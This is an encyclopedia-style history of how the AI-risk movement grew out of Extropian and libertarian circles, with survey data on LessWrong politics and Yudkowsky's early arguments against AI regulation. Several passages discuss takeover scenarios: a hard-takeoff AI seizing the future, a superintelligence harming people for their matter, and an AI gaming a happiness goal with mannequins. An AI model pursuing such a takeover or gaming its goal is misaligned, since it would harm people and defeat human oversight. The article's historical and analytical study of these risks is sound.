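# Libertarian roots of the AI-risk community and the "libertarian except for AI" stance

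## The communities the AI-risk movement came from

The AI-risk movement is a loose network of researchers, writers and donors who believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Its members speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They most fear superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Many of the people who first argued for this view at length came from online circles full of libertarians, who want government confined to a small role and most choices left to individuals and markets. After 2022, several of these people asked governments for strong limits on advanced AI while keeping their free-market views on most other matters, a stance called the AI exception.

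The history runs from a Californian magazine of 1988, through two mailing lists and a small research institute, to a handful of blogs.

### The Extropians

Transhumanists want to use science to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. The idea is older than its libertarian form. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) traces it to the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who between the wars expected socialist planners to remake human biology, and to Julian Huxley, a liberal internationalist and the first head of UNESCO. F. M. Esfandiary, a futurist who renamed himself FM-2030 and strongly influenced the Californian transhumanists who followed, considered capitalists and socialists equally doctrinaire.

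The libertarian version of transhumanism dates from 1988. Max More, a British philosophy student who had just arrived at the University of Southern California, and a fellow graduate student who wrote as T. O. Morrow published fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*, a word they used for the opposite of entropy. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, writes in his critical history *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) that the first issue named libertarian politics among the magazine's subjects. By 1991 the editors were printing essays on how private firms might supply law without a state. The Extropian mailing list opened that year, in August by More's recollection, and the Extropy Institute followed in 1992. More later recalled, in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, that the institute's two founders had no money.

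The extropians mailing list mattered more than the magazine. Its archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable copy, names notable members including Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a self-taught teenager; the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom; and Robin Hanson, who was moving from AI research into economics. Wei Dai, Hal Finney and Nick Szabo were also members, and all three were interested in digital money that no government could control.

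Libertarians set the tone on the Extropian mailing list, but subscribers did not have to share their politics. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, recalls that the list attracted people who enjoyed futuristic talk without being "joiners", and counts Hanson and Finney among the more thoughtful regulars. Ben Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher who knew several Extropians, wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that the vast majority of Extropians wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. That estimate looks high, since Hughes reports that 56 per cent of respondents to a poll of the list in early 2002 chose a libertarian or anarchist label.

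### Two kinds of libertarian

Consequentialist libertarians oppose most government action on the grounds that it tends to do more harm than good, while rights-based libertarians oppose it because it coerces people, whatever its results. The two groups usually agree on issues such as rent control and drug laws, so the difference can go unnoticed for years. It becomes apparent when there is good evidence that a particular coercive rule would save a great many lives. Consequentialists then have to weigh the evidence, but rights-based libertarians have to reject the rule anyway unless they can show that the activity it forbids already violates somebody's rights.

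Extropian texts contain both, often on the same page. The 1996 version of More's *The Extropian Principles*, which he posted to the list for newer subscribers, has five principles, and the political one is spontaneous order. Econlib's *The Power and Pervasiveness of Spontaneous Order* defines spontaneous orders as those that emerge without planning or intention; languages and market prices are the usual examples. More follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that no group of experts can understand an economy well enough to run it, and that prices carry more information than any organization could gather. This argument is consequentialist and depends on a factual premise, so it would not apply to any field where a few officials could know enough to act well.

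Elsewhere in the document More calls coercion "unacceptable to us", whether it is meant to serve the good of the whole or to protect the person coerced. That is the rights-based view, but in the next sentence he argues from results, saying that compulsion breeds ignorance and destroys personal responsibility. He does not seem to have felt a need to choose between the two arguments. The reading list is just as mixed. It includes David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which defends a society without a state mostly by how well it would work, and Jan Narveson's *The Libertarian Idea*, which argues for a general right to liberty. It also includes Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*.

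In September 1996 More told the list that self-ownership would replace spontaneous order. This looks like a move toward rights, since self-ownership, the claim that each person owns their own body and labour, is the classic starting point of rights-based libertarianism. But when a subscriber objected to the idea, More replied in September 1998 that it was mainly about psychology. In the same message, More wrote that existing markets are not optimal and that better liability rules might improve them. More also insisted on an explicit pro-market statement, because that was what set Extropians apart from other transhumanists.

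Six weeks later More announced that the principle of Open Society had replaced Spontaneous Order. In the finished text, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998), he describes law and government "as means to happiness and progress" and favours whichever laws best keep a society open and improving. The 1996 text credited "the market price system" with encouraging conservation and innovation, while the 1998 text credits "an effective economic system". Under a separate principle, self-direction, people should choose their own purposes and respect others who do the same. The sentence calling coercion unacceptable is unchanged.

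Hughes presents the revision as a retreat from anarcho-capitalism (replacing the state entirely with markets) and as partly a response to European transhumanists who began to organize in 1999 and 2000. The dates do not fit, since More had finished the revision by the end of 1998. Hughes also thinks the new reading list in economics and society still points toward anarcho-capitalism. Of its seven titles, only Friedman's argues for abolishing the state, and Hayek and Karl Popper, who are also on the list, defended having a state. By 1998 the official Extropian position was closer to the consequentialist kind, though it still included a rights-based sentence.

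As Goertzel reports it, Yudkowsky's libertarianism was consequentialist from the start. Yudkowsky traced it partly to his childhood, when loving, well-meaning adults harmed him because they did not understand him. He thought governments fail their citizens in the same way, and fail worst with cutting-edge technology. Because this objection rests on the effects of ignorance, it allows for exceptions where the effects would be different.

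More's remark about improving markets touched on externalities, a concept that both sides of the later dispute would use. An externality is a harm that an activity imposes on people who did not agree to bear it. For example, when a man burns garden waste to avoid a trip to the dump, the smoke gets into his neighbors' washing. Economists of most schools accept that markets handle such cases badly when left alone, but they disagree about the remedy. According to Goertzel, More proposed letting people own the air, on the theory that it was polluted because nobody owned it. Others in Extropian circles did not all rely on this answer. Robert Munafo, whose personal page *Extropianism* defends the movement against prophets of doom, credits both regulation and new technology for the improvement in American air in the 1970s.

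### From SL4 to the blogs

Yudkowsky thought that the Extropians should first build a machine smarter than any human, because it could solve life extension, nanotechnology and their other hard problems faster. The plan was a "seed AI", a program of moderate ability that would rewrite its own code to become more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to rewrite itself again. In February 2000 a mailing list, SL4, opened for people who already took such ideas for granted. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rank ideas about the future by how startling people find them.

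That July, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur whom Yudkowsky had met on the Extropian list. According to the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010), the institute was hardly more than SL4 itself in its first years, with a small set of subscribers that came from transhumanist and Extropian groups and included a few AI researchers. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

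MIRI's original long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, according to Yudkowsky's announcement of its charitable status, which the nanotechnology group Foresight published as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The announcement also mentions Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are benevolent toward people, and this became the group's main interest over the next few years. Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them, simply because it had a use for the matter they are made of. An encyclopedia entry on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the change of focus, from accelerating AI to managing its risks, to 2005. Yudkowsky still favored a technical remedy. He wanted someone to work out how to build the machine safely, and expected little from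 regulators.

The argument reached a wider public through Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. Hanson, an economist who had joined George Mason University in 1999, started it in November 2006 with backing from the institute that Bostrom ran at Oxford. Yudkowsky was the other main writer. George Mason's economists were unusually libertarian and unusually active as bloggers. Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok wrote Marginal Revolution, and Bryan Caplan wrote for EconLog. Readers who came for arguments about trade or voting found links to arguments about superintelligence.

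The department was also a home of public choice, the branch of economics that explains government conduct by the incentives of politicians, officials and voters. James Buchanan, who taught there, had won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics for his work in the field. For example, a mayor may repave the main street before an election and leave the old sewers alone because voters see the street. Regulatory capture is a special case in which a regulated industry comes to steer its regulator to its own advantage. If a city's taxi owners persuade the licensing board to issue no new licences, the board protects them from competition and passengers pay higher fares.

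Public choice gave the community a second reason to distrust government. More's principles emphasize what officials cannot know and how power corrupts. Public choice adds that officials who know what would help may still have their own reasons to do something else. Anyone who wants the state to control AI would need different answers to these objections, because better expertise might reduce officials' ignorance but would not change their incentives.

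In 2009 Yudkowsky's essays moved from Overcoming Bias to a new community site, LessWrong. One of its most popular contributors, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. The rationalist community, which grew around these blogs, was more politically mixed than the Extropian list had been. Alexander had written a long rebuttal of libertarianism before starting Slate Star Codex. From about 2010 the rationalists also overlapped with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Its founders were moral philosophers at Oxford with no particular attachment to free markets.

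### Why these circles

Libertarians were not the first to worry about AI. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably take control eventually. Norbert Wiener, the left-wing founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to interrupt them. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965 and said its benefits depended on the machine staying docile. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, went further in 2000 and asked researchers to give up some lines of work in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. According to Hughes, the Extropians responded by announcing a political action group to fight Joy and other opponents of new technology.

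Bostrom was on the list but did not share its politics. In the late 1990s, he and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of all political views. Its founding declaration says it would be tragic if "intelligent life went extinct" through a disaster or war involving advanced technology, and the accompanying questions and answers discuss public policy to prevent that. Hughes contrasts this with the Extropians, who generally dismissed such concerns or trusted markets to deal with them. So among transhumanists, the less libertarian wing brought concern about extinction into the official documents.

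The first people to work steadily on the problem as a group came largely from this milieu, and the best-supported explanation is that its members took radical technology seriously when few others did. In his 1996 principles, More treats AI and "uploading", the transfer of a mind into a computer, as things to prepare for. In the 2002 poll, only 21 per cent of respondents thought that no single breakthrough would reshape humanity's future, and the average date given for one was 2017. Bostrom judges that the best of the online discussions were far ahead of anything in books or journals. Taking the technology seriously was close to a precondition for working on the problem, because someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has no reason to ask whether it would be safe. It was plainly not enough, since most Extropians had the same expectations and were cheerful about them.

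A tolerance for odd conclusions may have helped the movement discuss AI risk, though the evidence is mixed. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who sat on the Extropy Institute's board, told an interviewer that robots would leave humanity behind like a spent rocket stage, and he remained a hero of the movement. A group that can discuss that calmly can also discuss whether it would be a catastrophe. But Hughes describes a mailing list full of abusive attacks on dissenters, some of whom left. The group seems to have tolerated strange ideas about technology better than unfashionable political views.

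The idea that these thinkers got to AI risk by reasoning from incentives is mostly conjecture. They did admire the method. More's 1996 text recommends game theory and decision theory, and the Ottawa Citizen (1995) ranked Hanson, who applied economics to a world of uploaded minds, chief among the Extropian thinkers. Asking what an official is rewarded for is also similar to asking what a machine is built to pursue. Yet Hanson, the best economist of the group, argued against Yudkowsky's view that a single AI could suddenly take over in their 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias. His disagreement is evidence against the idea, because he should have been the first to be alarmed about AI if economic reasoning led to that alarm.

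Some of the movement's early figures worked outside universities. Yudkowsky had no degree, and no department in 2000 would have hired anyone to make superintelligence friendly. An institute that answered only to a few donors could spend years on a question that had no journals or grant committees. It would take a comparison with other amateur groups to tell whether that freedom produced the idea or only let one determined person pursue it. Turing, Wiener and Good had all reached the basic worry while holding academic posts, and Bostrom developed it while holding one.

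## What surveys show about the community's politics

Libertarians have been a large minority of LessWrong's readers since surveys of the site began. When Scott Alexander first surveyed it in 2009, 45 per cent of those who gave a usable answer about politics were libertarians, more than chose any other label. That share had fallen to about a quarter by 2014 and was about the same in 2023. By contrast, most Extropians polled in 2002 were libertarians or anarchists.

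Alexander ran the surveys until 2014, and a volunteer who posts as Screwtape revived them in 2022. The table covers seven of them. LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of posts on the site, also lists surveys from 2016, 2017, 2020 and 2024. Screwtape kept the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) open into January 2026.

| Year | Respondents | Usable answers on politics | Libertarians | Published share | Share of usable answers | Answers on offer |
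|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 138 | 62 | 45% | 44.9% | Liberal, libertarian, socialist, conservative, communist; some write-ins |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 1,053 | 352 | 32.3% | 33.4% | The same five labels |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 1,155 | 359 | 30.3% | 31.1% | The same five labels |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 1,594 | 437 | 26.7% | 27.4% | The same five labels |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 1,456 | 379 | 25.2% | 26.0% | "Social democratic" replaces "socialist" |
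| 2022 | 186 | 165 | 56 | 33.9% | 33.9% | Nine labels and a write-in |
| 2023 | 558 | 493 | 124 | 25.2% | 25.2% | Eleven labels, no write-in |

From 2011 to 2014, Alexander published percentages of everyone who took part. The figures for the other years are percentages of those who gave a usable answer, so the second column of shares uses that basis for all seven surveys.

### How much of the change is real

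If the respondents were a random sample of LessWrong's readers, the margin of error for a share p among n people would be about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A range extending that far on either side of the survey figure would include the true share 19 times in 20. In 2009 the share was 44.9 per cent of 138 respondents, which gives a margin of 8.3 points, so the true share could have been from 37 to 53 per cent. For 2022, with 165 answers, the margin is 7.2 points and the range is 27 to 41 per cent. For 2023, with 493 answers, the margin is 3.8 points.

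The fall in the libertarian share after 2009 is less certain than it looks, because 28 of the 166 people in the 2009 sample gave no answer that Alexander could count. Some of them refused every label and sent him manifestos. Without those 28, the fall is 11.5 points, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 8.8 with samples of these sizes. But if none of the 28 were libertarians, the libertarian share in 2009 was 37 per cent, and the difference from 2011 could be due to chance.

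The decline from 2011 to 2013 is better established. Alexander offered the same five labels each time, and more than a thousand people answered each survey. The libertarian share of usable answers fell by six percentage points, and the margin of error for that difference was about 3.6 points. In 2014 he changed "socialist" to "social democratic" but kept the description beside it. About eight percent of respondents switched from "liberal" to the new label, while the libertarian share barely changed.

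The jump in the libertarian share in 2022 is probably not a revival. Screwtape (2023), in *2022 Survey Results*, explains that the lack of advertising was deliberate, and 172 of the 186 responses arrived in the first week. The next year's survey had three times as many respondents, and the libertarian share was 8.8 points lower, barely more than the 8.2 points that chance could produce. Respondents in both years had spent about six years in the community on average, so an influx of longtime members does not explain the difference. Screwtape suspected that the write-in option had drawn votes away from "liberal", but it cannot have drawn many. Only ten people ended up under "other", and if all ten had chosen "liberal", the libertarians would still have led by 56 to 55.

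These margins don't account for who chose to respond. Alexander's *2012 Survey Results* (2012) mentions people who seemed to centre their lives on the community but had never taken the survey. A third of those who took it that year had no account on the site. Only 40 per cent of the 2013 respondents said they had also answered in 2012, so results can change between years because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind.

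Newcomers account for part of the decline. A reader reanalysed the data in a comment on Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* (2011) and found that longer-standing members were more likely to be libertarian. The reader guessed that this was a legacy of the relatively libertarian Overcoming Bias. The share of respondents who had been around since Overcoming Bias fell from 28 per cent in 2011 to 14 per cent in 2014, while a growing share arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction.

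A rough calculation suggests that the halving of the Overcoming Bias veterans' share explains only about two points of the seven-point fall in the percentage of libertarians. It assumes that the veterans stayed 45 per cent libertarian throughout, like the 2009 sample, which would make everyone else about 29 per cent libertarian in 2011. The rest of the fall has to come from later arrivals being less libertarian than earlier ones, from libertarians leaving, or from members changing their views.

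### What respondents meant by the label

The share of people who call themselves libertarian depends heavily on which labels a survey offers. In 2012 Alexander asked the same people the question in more than one form. On the main version, 30.3 per cent chose "libertarian". On a second version, which replaced "liberal" and "socialist" with "progressive" and added "reactionary" and "other", 23.5 per cent did. That difference is about as large as the decline from 2011 to 2014. When respondents could write in their own label, 91 put "libertarian" and 102 put "left-libertarian", a label common among people who want both a smaller state and more economic equality.

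Some of the 2012 respondents also reported their scores on the Political Compass, an online quiz that rates views on economics and personal freedom on separate scales from −10 to 10. At least three quarters of the 476 people who gave a score were left of centre on economics, and the median was −3.4. The median for personal freedom was −5.2, well toward the libertarian end. People who take an online quiz may not be typical, but the scores suggest that the average reader cared more about liberty in private life than about free markets. Answers on particular policies were also mixed. In 2022 the average respondent wanted slightly lower taxes (2.7 on a scale with a midpoint of 3) but also leaned toward a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone (3.7).

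Few of LessWrong's libertarians belonged to the Libertarian Party. In the 2013 survey, 437 respondents called themselves libertarians, while 31 respondents were members of the party. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* counts 26 people registered with the Libertarian Party, 72 Republicans and 358 Democrats. PRRI, a polling organization, found that 89 per cent of libertarians in the wider American public had an unfavorable view of the Democratic Party. LessWrong's libertarians may be different, but it is hard to be sure because the published tables do not break down party registration by political label.

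The word "liberal" is also ambiguous. About half the respondents live outside the United States, and in much of Europe a liberal is someone who favors free markets, which is closer to an American libertarian than to an American liberal. Some European libertarians may therefore have chosen "liberal". If many had, excluding respondents outside the United States should raise the libertarian share. Screwtape tried this with several years of data and was somewhat surprised to find that the share fell.

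Distrust of government went well beyond the people who called themselves libertarians, so a reader who doubted regulators' competence was not necessarily a libertarian. In 2023 Screwtape asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that the government is good at balancing costs against benefits. The average was 2.0, and at least three quarters of the 394 people who answered chose 3 or lower. The survey didn't include a comparison group, so the general public might have been just as skeptical.

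The kind of libertarian matters more to the AI exception than the number. Most libertarians on LessWrong were probably consequentialists, who judge actions by their results and so could accept a coercive rule if it prevented a large enough disaster. In Alexander's 2009 survey, 94 of the 128 people who answered a question about moral theory, or 73.4 per cent, were consequentialists. Only 15 were deontologists, who think some actions are wrong whatever the results. Alexander did not publish a table showing moral theory by political view, but even if all 15 had been libertarians, they would have made up only about a quarter of the 62 libertarians. In 2011 there were 49 deontologists and 352 libertarians, so the maximum share was about 14 per cent.

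The combination of libertarianism and consequentialism puzzled one commenter in 2009, who thought of libertarianism as a doctrine about processes rather than outcomes. Another replied that the libertarian writing they had read was mostly by economists arguing from results. The first commenter answered that people often hold a principle for its own sake and work out consequentialist reasons for it afterwards. The survey cannot settle this because it recorded which theory people endorsed, not what motivated them. People who hold libertarianism on principle should be slower to accept a strong case for an exception than people who hold it because of its results.

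### Effective altruists and Astral Codex Ten readers

Effective altruists are much less libertarian than LessWrong readers. In the 2024 EA Survey, 70 per cent of respondents leaned left, 11.9 per cent were in the center, 7.3 per cent were libertarian and 4.5 per cent leaned right. Unlike the LessWrong question, this one offered "libertarian" as an alternative to a place on the left–right scale, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about eighteen points. In the 2012 LessWrong survey, the change of labels shifted the result by seven points.

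LessWrong users and effective altruists overlap unevenly. In 2023, 28 per cent of LessWrong respondents considered themselves effective altruists and another 35 per cent said "sorta". But only 8.2 per cent of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. Screwtape concludes that most effective altruists are not part of LessWrong, though with many warnings about comparing different questions from different years. If that is right, the people working on AI risk would have moved left as a group when effective altruists joined them, even if no libertarian changed their mind.

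Alexander's surveys of his own blog's readers are much bigger. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* is based on 5,981 people, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* on almost as many. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* treats the blog's readers as a reasonable approximation of the rationalist community. This is risky for politics, because in the 2022 survey only 936 of 6,791 readers said without qualification that they belonged to the LessWrong community, and 3,009 said they did not belong at all. Alexander also reworded the "neoreactionary" option that year, which makes it harder to compare the answers with earlier ones.

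### Politics and worry about AI

Most respondents to the 2011 and 2014 LessWrong surveys did not name AI as the catastrophe they feared most. In 2011, 16.5 per cent named unfriendly AI, slightly fewer than named an engineered pandemic, and in 2014 the figure for AI was 16.2 per cent. The site later focused far more on AI, and the share of respondents who worked or studied in the field rose from 2.8 per cent in 2014 to 15.6 per cent in 2023. About a quarter of respondents were libertarian in both years, so the increase in AI specialists does not seem to have changed the libertarian share much.

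The closest test of whether libertarians worried more about AI is a 2014 survey in which respondents rated their agreement with MIRI's mission from 1 to 5. Agreement rose very slightly with support for a basic income, with a correlation of 0.107 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The published list includes correlations as weak as 0.096, but none between MIRI's mission and views on taxes or the minimum wage, the two questions on which libertarians differ most clearly from others. Economic views were therefore almost useless for predicting which ordinary readers took the risk seriously. This does not rule out a connection among the founders, who reached their views years earlier and in much smaller groups.

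No survey measures how common the AI exception is. That would require asking the same people whether they oppose most regulation and whether they want strong government limits on advanced AI. Screwtape's 2023 survey included questions about when AI would match human experts and how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without a catastrophe, but none about what governments should do about AI. The number of self-described libertarians is not an upper limit on how many people make the exception, because people who call themselves liberals can also oppose most regulation.

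The share of libertarians among readers is also a poor guide to the views of leading figures. Surveys count Yudkowsky and a visitor who never posts equally, and in 2012 only 8.6 per cent of respondents had published in the main section of the site. The 2011 reanalysis offers a little evidence about the people in between. Libertarian views correlated with time spent in the community, but not with karma (the points users give one another for good contributions) or with how much of Yudkowsky's writing a person had read. So highly rated contributors were not noticeably more libertarian than the rest. A correlation across hundreds of people would not reveal the views of the few at the top, who were themselves divided: Yudkowsky was a libertarian and Alexander a critic of libertarianism. The libertarians who now publicly argue for limits on AI are an even smaller, self-selected group, so the evidence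 for their views has to come from what each of them has written.

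## The early view that government regulation would not help

In June 2001, when MIRI was less than a year old, Yudkowsky published a detailed case against regulating AI. For about twenty years, he and his colleagues kept to its main conclusion, that governments could do little to make superintelligence safe and so the useful work was technical. Several of them changed their minds after 2022, and critics have since complained that the early view led to lost time. Most of the arguments for that view were guesses about hardware, secrecy and foreign rivals, which people of any politics, not only libertarians, could have made.

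### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes how to design a benevolent AI and ends with a chapter on policy. In it, he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology altogether), and a plus sign beside "selective support" (helping the projects one likes).

Yudkowsky thought one force already favored safety, since the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to understand how to make an AI benevolent. He expected a committee to impose whatever its members found most plausible instead. Every mandatory rule he had heard proposed called for some "unbreakable" or "nonremovable" feature, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He considered this hopeless, because once an AI no longer wanted to be friendly, its makers would already have lost. If Congress acted at all, he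 expected its rules to be "completely unworkable".

Yudkowsky thought a review board could do some good even if it was less wise than the best researchers, as long as at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. But the board would also force its ideas on all the better projects, and he preferred to trust the process that had put the smartest people in the lead.

Even a correct theory would be hard to enforce. Yudkowsky compared the task to passing a law that programmers must write modular code (code divided into self-contained parts). Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that looked modular but probably wasn't. He doubted that anyone could write a rule that a court could check and that would guarantee a friendly AI. Informal pressure seemed better to him because the people applying it could judge for themselves how a project was going.

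He objected to Bill Joy's use of "we" when discussing relinquishment. He argued that humanity was not united enough to give anything up, so a ban would only pass the work to countries that ignored it, then to smaller groups, and finally to "a lone hacker in a basement". Anyone who hoped to halt the progress of computer chips, he said, should first try abolishing nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

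Yudkowsky also thought delay would make the problem harder. As chips improve, building an AI takes less insight, but making one friendly takes just as much. A ban that slowed AI research but not chip development would therefore let less and less capable people build an AI. With enough computing power, he thought, one might even arise by accident.

This argument weakens the earlier one about bright researchers. If insight matters less every year, the leading projects may not be the ones that understand the most. Yudkowsky accepted that computing power would eventually make AI much easier to build than to make friendly, so the advantage of insight he relied on would shrink. He concluded that friendly AI should come soon. The same reasoning could support restricting hardware, but Yudkowsky thought such restrictions were impossible. He also did not want computing to fall behind other technologies,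 because he hoped a friendly AI would arrive in time to help with dangers such as nanotechnology.

### The dispute with Bill Hibbard

Two years later, Hibbard (2003), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attacked this part of the theory on the SL4 mailing list. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, he argued that MIRI had ignored politics. Researchers might want their AI to serve everybody, he argued, but the companies and governments that owned the five-billion-dollar computers would choose its goals, and they would choose profit or military power. Only a strong public movement, working through elected government and an agency to monitor AI, could change those goals. Hibbard compared such regulation to the rules that stop companies from selling dangerous cars. Like public choice economists, he reasoned from incentives, but he considered the incentives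 of corporations as well as those of the state.

Yudkowsky replied on 10 May 2003 that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. A company that tried to build a superintelligence devoted to its profits would not get them, he argued, because it would not understand how to make the machine do what it meant. People fighting over an AI's values were therefore "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves. But if an AI could not rapidly improve itself, he was willing to leave it to ordinary politics.

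Hibbard answered that government workers already judge the safety of nuclear plants, and nobody thinks that is simple. Ben Goertzel then pointed out that Hibbard and Yudkowsky were imagining different events. In a "hard takeoff", an AI improves itself to superintelligence too fast for anyone to intervene, while in a "soft takeoff" the change is gradual and leaves time for inspection and peer review. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and superintelligence, long enough for a frightened public to demand action. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a ban was impossible and thought regulation would be counterproductive until machines showed real intelligence.

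On 26 May Yudkowsky asked Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said every previous advocate of regulation had failed to do so.

Three days later, Hibbard proposed a rule that required any machine that learned and could perform at least N operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial goal. Experts on human behavior would train a program to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. He guessed that N should be about 10^15, which was 25 times the speed of the supercomputer he gave as an example of the kind of facility where machine intelligence would first appear.

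Most of Hibbard's answer dealt with enforcement. He proposed to control chips at the factory, because there are far fewer chip factories than chips. Any chip faster than N/M, with M set at 1,000 or 10,000, would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem and stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. With M at 1,000, the limit would be 10^12 operations a second, which he thought plenty for home graphics and sound. In the strict version of his plan, the government would run the only advanced project, like the Manhattan Project. In a looser version, private projects could get licenses and would have inspectors inside their design teams. Police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate.

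Hibbard also listed ways the plan could fail. Someone might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStations and hire brilliant designers.

Yudkowsky objected that a pleasure drug would satisfy Hibbard's rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said the machine would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace people with the mannequins. He also said that democracy has no divine right and that Congress cannot understand how little it knows. Hibbard replied that any intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's simple pleasure in milk and warmth grows into love for its mother. He said people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or MIRI.

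Yudkowsky had the better argument about the rule itself. Hibbard gave no good reason why a machine should develop as a baby does, and a machine could understand what people mean by happiness while pursuing the smiles its designers had taught it to count. Yudkowsky had also warned in 2001 that well-meaning people would write plausible but disastrous ideas into law, and Hibbard had done what he predicted.

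Hibbard did better on enforcement. None of the objections he quoted in his reply concerned the chip controls, the licenses or the inspectors. Yudkowsky had agreed earlier that month that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people who did not understand intelligence might use them to produce an AI by brute force. A cap on large clusters would have stopped those people, so by Yudkowsky's own reasoning it came close to meeting his challenge, provided that nobody combined it with Hibbard's goal. The cap would still have failed if a small computer was enough to produce an AI, and nobody knew in 2003 how much computing power that would take. It would also have failed if other countries refused to join, a problem Hibbard himself called disturbing.

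The argument did not change either man's mind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky wrote that he would worry about terrorists building an AI after he had finished worrying about brilliant, well-intentioned researchers with venture capital. He described "screaming about politics" as a tempting distraction that only felt like progress. Hibbard (2005) replied in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that, under this advice, AI would be safe only if MIRI built it before anyone else. He thought MIRI would lose that race to Google, IBM or the Department of Defense, and that if it somehow won, the government would seize the project, as it had suppressed a Wisconsin professor's encryption device in 1977. The following May, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked him whether MIRI meant to take over the world before governments could react and, if not,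 how anyone would enforce a friendly design without government.

### Strategies for everyone, most people or a few

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited, Yudkowsky (2008; draft dated August 2006) sorted ways of reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a legislature or the world's governments, to cooperate, but can still work if some defect. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.

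Which kind of strategy could work depended on how much damage one AI could do. If no single AI could cause a global catastrophe, it would be enough for most AIs to be friendly, and Yudkowsky saw a use for legislation. A law might require researchers to report their safety strategies publicly, or penalize those whose AIs caused harm. But he thought it more likely that the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement would decide the future by itself. If that AI was friendly, it could protect humanity from later ones, so a single project could succeed on everyone's behalf, though it would have to solve an extremely difficult problem on the first try.

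In the worst case, any AI could destroy humanity and no friendly AI could prevent people from building more. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing from a deck of cards until the ace of clubs turns up. Dewey (2015) used the same idea in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* to argue that the chance of survival falls exponentially until somebody ends the period of risk. If each project carries an independent risk p of catastrophe, the chance of surviving n projects is (1 − p)^n, so with a 5 per cent risk per project, the chance of surviving twenty is about 36 per cent.

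Yudkowsky classified strategies by how many people had to cooperate, and this led him to favor a small research group over a political campaign. A small group can speed up a good technology, but slowing a dangerous one takes a majority, and stopping it altogether usually takes everybody. He reckoned that a hundred million dollars would be hard to raise but still vastly easier to get than global political change. Political movements take decades and many people's whole working lives, and their odds look better than they are because history books leave out most of the movements that failed.

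The argument is weakest in its comparison of costs. The money raised would pay only for an attempt, and Yudkowsky did not estimate the chance that it would succeed. If that chance was very small, a political campaign could have been the better choice even if it cost much more. Hibbard's chip controls also fit awkwardly into the scheme, because they would need the agreement of only the few countries with advanced chip factories but could restrain researchers worldwide who had not agreed to them.

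Yudkowsky still held to the local strategy in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he told the grantmaker's staff that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem, that he did not expect this to change, and that MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it".

### "Politics is the Mind-Killer"

Readers who wanted a reason to stay out of politics could find one in Yudkowsky's February 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which was not about AI policy but offered advice to people who write about science or clear thinking. He argued that humans evolved in small groups where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get a person killed, and that people therefore treat arguments as soldiers. They support every argument on their own side and attack every argument on the other, even if they are level-headed at work.

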